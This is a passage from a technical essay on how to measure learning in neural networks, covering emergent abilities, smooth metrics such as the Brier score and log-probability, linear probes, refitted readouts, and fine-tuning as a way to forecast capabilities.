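The Brier score, another smooth measure, improved before the loss reached 2.2. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it all the probability. It scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, for an average of 1.5. If it instead gives every option 0.25, it always scores 0.75. This halves its average score, but the model still can't tell which option is right. Du and colleagues found that their models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. *Why are LLMs'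 abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes more generally that the dispute depends on what a metric implies about mastery of the task as well as on its mathematical form.

Other replies looked at small networks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored addition models by the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously during training. Models that differed only in their random seeds still fell into separate clusters, so the scoring threshold was not the only cause of the split. But this measure depends only on the worst token, and an average over tokens might separate the models less clearly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time. Some of these measures may not be independent, since average word length and vocabulary both change when a model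 begins to produce real words.

Both sides can be right about different tasks, since a smooth score can reveal only progress that has already reached the outputs.

The choice of smooth score also matters. In their 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely several scores followed the computation used in training. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the available options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The Brier score did about as badly, and accuracy did worse.

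The log-probability of the correct answer is the most predictable score, but also the least specific. Suppose a model learns that one of four letters must come next, and the probability of each rises from 0.001 to 0.2. The log-probability of the correct letter improves by 5.3 nats, but its share of the four letters' total probability stays at 25% because the model still can't choose between them. Reporting both numbers would show that the model had learned the four options without learning which was correct.

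### Equal accuracy, different representations

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. Half had standard training and half had dropout, which switches off random hidden units at each step. The two groups reached nearly the same accuracy.

Lässig then shuffled the ten rows of each readout, computed the cosines between them and trained a decoder on many such networks to identify which digit each row stood for. On new networks, the decoder was right about 25% of the time for those with standard training and 75% for those trained with dropout. On untrained networks it was right 10% of the time, the same as guessing. Matching each network directly to an average of five reference networks raised accuracy to 38% for standard training and 100% for dropout.

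This decoder uses the readout's weights and no representations of images, so it is not a probe. The 25% means that the similarities between the standard networks' rows identified the digits less reliably from one network to another, not that those networks had learned less about digits.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved how much freedom a two-layer linear network has. If W₁ and W₂ are its layers and Q is any invertible matrix, then

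(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so replacing the hidden representation h with Qh leaves every output unchanged. In the cats and dogs example, the second coordinate could become ten times as large and the readout's weights on it a tenth as large. Every score would stay the same. But an indoor cat and an outdoor cat, which used to be as far apart as an indoor cat and an indoor dog, would now be ten times as far apart as those two.

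Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues changed the hidden activations of a network trained on MNIST so that the activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network's answers on the training set did not change. We can also add hidden units that respond to whatever we choose but have outgoing weights of zero. A probe could read those units even though they can't affect the network's answers.

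Such representations are possible but not necessarily typical. Braun and colleagues found that a linear network can generalise well or be robust to noisy inputs and still have them, but not if it is robust to noise in its weights. Robustness to weight noise favours small representations and small readout weights, and in those solutions the training data fully determine the similarities between items. Training that keeps weights small may have the same effect.

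The theory also explains why a probe needs refitting at every checkpoint. A decoder fitted to the first representation quickly became inaccurate as the weights drifted between solutions with identical outputs.

### Four combinations of probe and output

Two networks with equal accuracy can differ in the geometry of their representations. But if the last representation contained no information about the labels, accuracy would be no better than chance, because the readout is itself a linear classifier on that representation. In the following table, a probe score counts as high if it clearly beats the untrained baseline and the other controls. The probe and the network are tested on the same questions.

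| Probe | Native accuracy | What this supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The information is available and expressed. | Do the answers depend on the direction the probe found? |
| High | Low | The information is available, but the answers do not express it. | Would more training or a new readout help? |
| Low | Low | Neither measure has found the information. | Is the network learning part of the rule, or encoding the answer in a form the probe can't read? |
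| Low | High | On the last layer, the probe has probably failed. | Did it have too few examples or too strong a penalty? |

When a probe of an earlier layer scores low but native accuracy is high, the low score may be accurate, because later layers may still compute the answer. When both scores are low, the network may be making progress that neither score detects, as happens with the relevant weights in sparse parity. When both are high, the network may still be relying on a cue such as the background of a photograph, which only new test images or an intervention would reveal.

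### Fine-tuning as a test

When a probe finds the right answer inside a network that fails to give it, fine-tuning can test whether the network can learn to give it with little further training. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, using checkpoints of the open language model OpenLLaMA that scored close to chance on ordinary prompts. Fine-tuned checkpoints began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in pretraining, than checkpoints that were only prompted. Fine-tuning on more task examples moved this point earlier still.

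Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning revealed the ability or taught it. But their curves show that the weakest checkpoints stayed near chance after the same fine-tuning, so the later ones must have gained something in pretraining that made the task learnable. That could be information about the answers or only a better starting point for learning them.

A small improvement in accuracy may also mean very little. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, always giving the most common answer from the training examples is right 2.6% of the time. A useful control would therefore be to fine-tune an untrained network on the same examples as the early checkpoint.

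Evaluators have since applied the idea to finished models, under the name "train-before-test". Models differ in how familiar they are with a kind of task, so each one trains on the task before it is scored. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, without a separate training set. Before this step, models ranked substantially differently on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA. Afterwards the two rankings agreed much better.

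This suggests that some of the original differences came from familiarity with the task. Better agreement doesn't prove that any particular model had the ability before training, because training could have taught all the models similar skills. The paper also checks its method on held-out test sets, in case the models had overfitted the training questions.

### Stopping a run, comparing recipes and forecasting

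Suppose accuracy has been flat for a long time and a developer is deciding whether to stop training. If the correct answer's share of the probability is still rising on the same questions, stopping would be premature. If that share is flat but the probe is improving, the developer should try refitting the readout, which takes far less compute than continuing the run. If the refit fails, the model may still succeed with more training. No later readout worked on Pythia-6.9B's representations from step 512, but the model chose the right verbs by step 2,000.

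If the probe's score is flat too, the case for stopping training is stronger but not conclusive, because networks learning parity can perform at chance for most of their training. The time similar networks took to learn the same task is then a better guide to whether to stop than any score from the current run.

Early in training, one training recipe may have higher accuracy than another only because its readout learns faster. In the experiment with three readout speeds, that advantage had almost disappeared by the last checkpoint. Refitting the readout for every recipe, with the same examples and settings, would remove much of the accuracy difference caused by readout speed.

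Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can also help choose between training recipes. They compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. All the checkpoints with 3 billion parameters were at chance on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, but their results after fine-tuning correctly predicted which version would beat chance first. Because losses on different training texts are not comparable, they used both versions' loss on a common third text. This is only one comparison. A broader test would count how often an indicator correctly predicts the better of two recipes. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) does this with measures such as perplexity, a transformation of the loss.

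Accuracy near zero is little help in forecasting. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) assembles sets of seven models that score at most 0.81% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and at most 3.0% on HLE, a set of very difficult questions. A researcher would need roughly 5,500 answers from each model for the difference between 0.5% and 0.8% accuracy to be statistically significant.

Snell and colleagues forecast from fine-tuned models instead. If L is a checkpoint's pretraining loss and D the number of fine-tuning examples, they model accuracy as

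A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.

B is the accuracy expected from guessing, and E(D) is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. The paper fits the curve to checkpoints fine-tuned on different amounts of data, D, then reduces D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

On four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true one. For MMLU and GSM8K, the researchers could forecast successfully from models that had used about a quarter of the necessary computation. For the other two tests, they needed models that had used about half. They could check these forecasts because larger open models could already do all four tests. They could not do the same for their forecast on a harder programming test, which placed the LLaMA 2 family's most likely turning point at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. That is far beyond the family's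 largest model. Forecasts can reach much further once an ability is visible. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's prediction of performance 1,000 times ahead in computation.

### Four measurements on the same items

A study of learning should report four measurements at each checkpoint, all on the same held-out items.

| Measurement | How to take it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Native accuracy | Use the network's own readout and the usual scoring rule. | Performance in use |
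| Smooth score | Report the log-probability of the correct answer and its share among the allowed answers. | Progress below accuracy's threshold |
| Probe | Fit it to separate labelled items, and repeat the procedure on an untrained network. | Information that the answers may not reflect |
| Refitted readout | Fit a new last layer with the original output format, using only examples from the network's training data. | What a change to the last layer alone could achieve |

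A probe that reads the last layer and predicts the network's own classes is the same kind of classifier as the refitted readout. The two differ in the examples used to fit them. As in the modular-addition experiments, the refitted readout uses only the labels the network trained on. A probe on a middle layer can also show information that disappears before the last layer.

Measuring accuracy at many checkpoints is already a large job. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) evaluated checkpoints from six pretraining runs on six benchmarks, which took more than 13 million evaluations of single items. Storing one representation of 4,096 numbers for each evaluation, at two bytes per number, would take a manageable 106 gigabytes or so. The network already computes these representations when it answers.

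The more demanding requirements are labelled examples for the probe, repeated fits with different seeds and access to the weights. A complete readout for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have about 205 million weights at this width, so refitting only the rows for the allowed answers makes sense for most tests. Fine-tuning takes far more resources than the four basic measurements and is best kept for checkpoints where a probe has found a gap.

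Probes can also lead researchers to predict too much, because choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the score. If probes on 30 layers were all guessing on 100 two-way questions, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 60% on average. Real layers are correlated, so the effect would usually be smaller, but researchers should still choose the untrained network's best layer from the same set for comparison. Choosing the layer using separate questions is safer still.

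Flexible fitting can also hide differences between models. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used 20 vision models to simulate human judgements of which of three images was the odd one out, then fitted a linear transformation of each model's features to the simulated answers. Even with millions of trials, the model that had generated the answers gave the best predictions less than 80% of the time. An ordinary probe has far fewer adjustable weights than these transformations, so the problem should be milder there. Even so, the network with the highest probe score may not be the one that has learned the most.

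Researchers who use a probe to forecast abilities should also record the forecasts that fail. They should fix the layer, the threshold and the expected delay in advance, then follow every case in which the probe's score passes the threshold, including those where the outputs never improve. If the score passed the threshold for 100 abilities and only 20 of them later appeared, the forecasts would be right one time in five.
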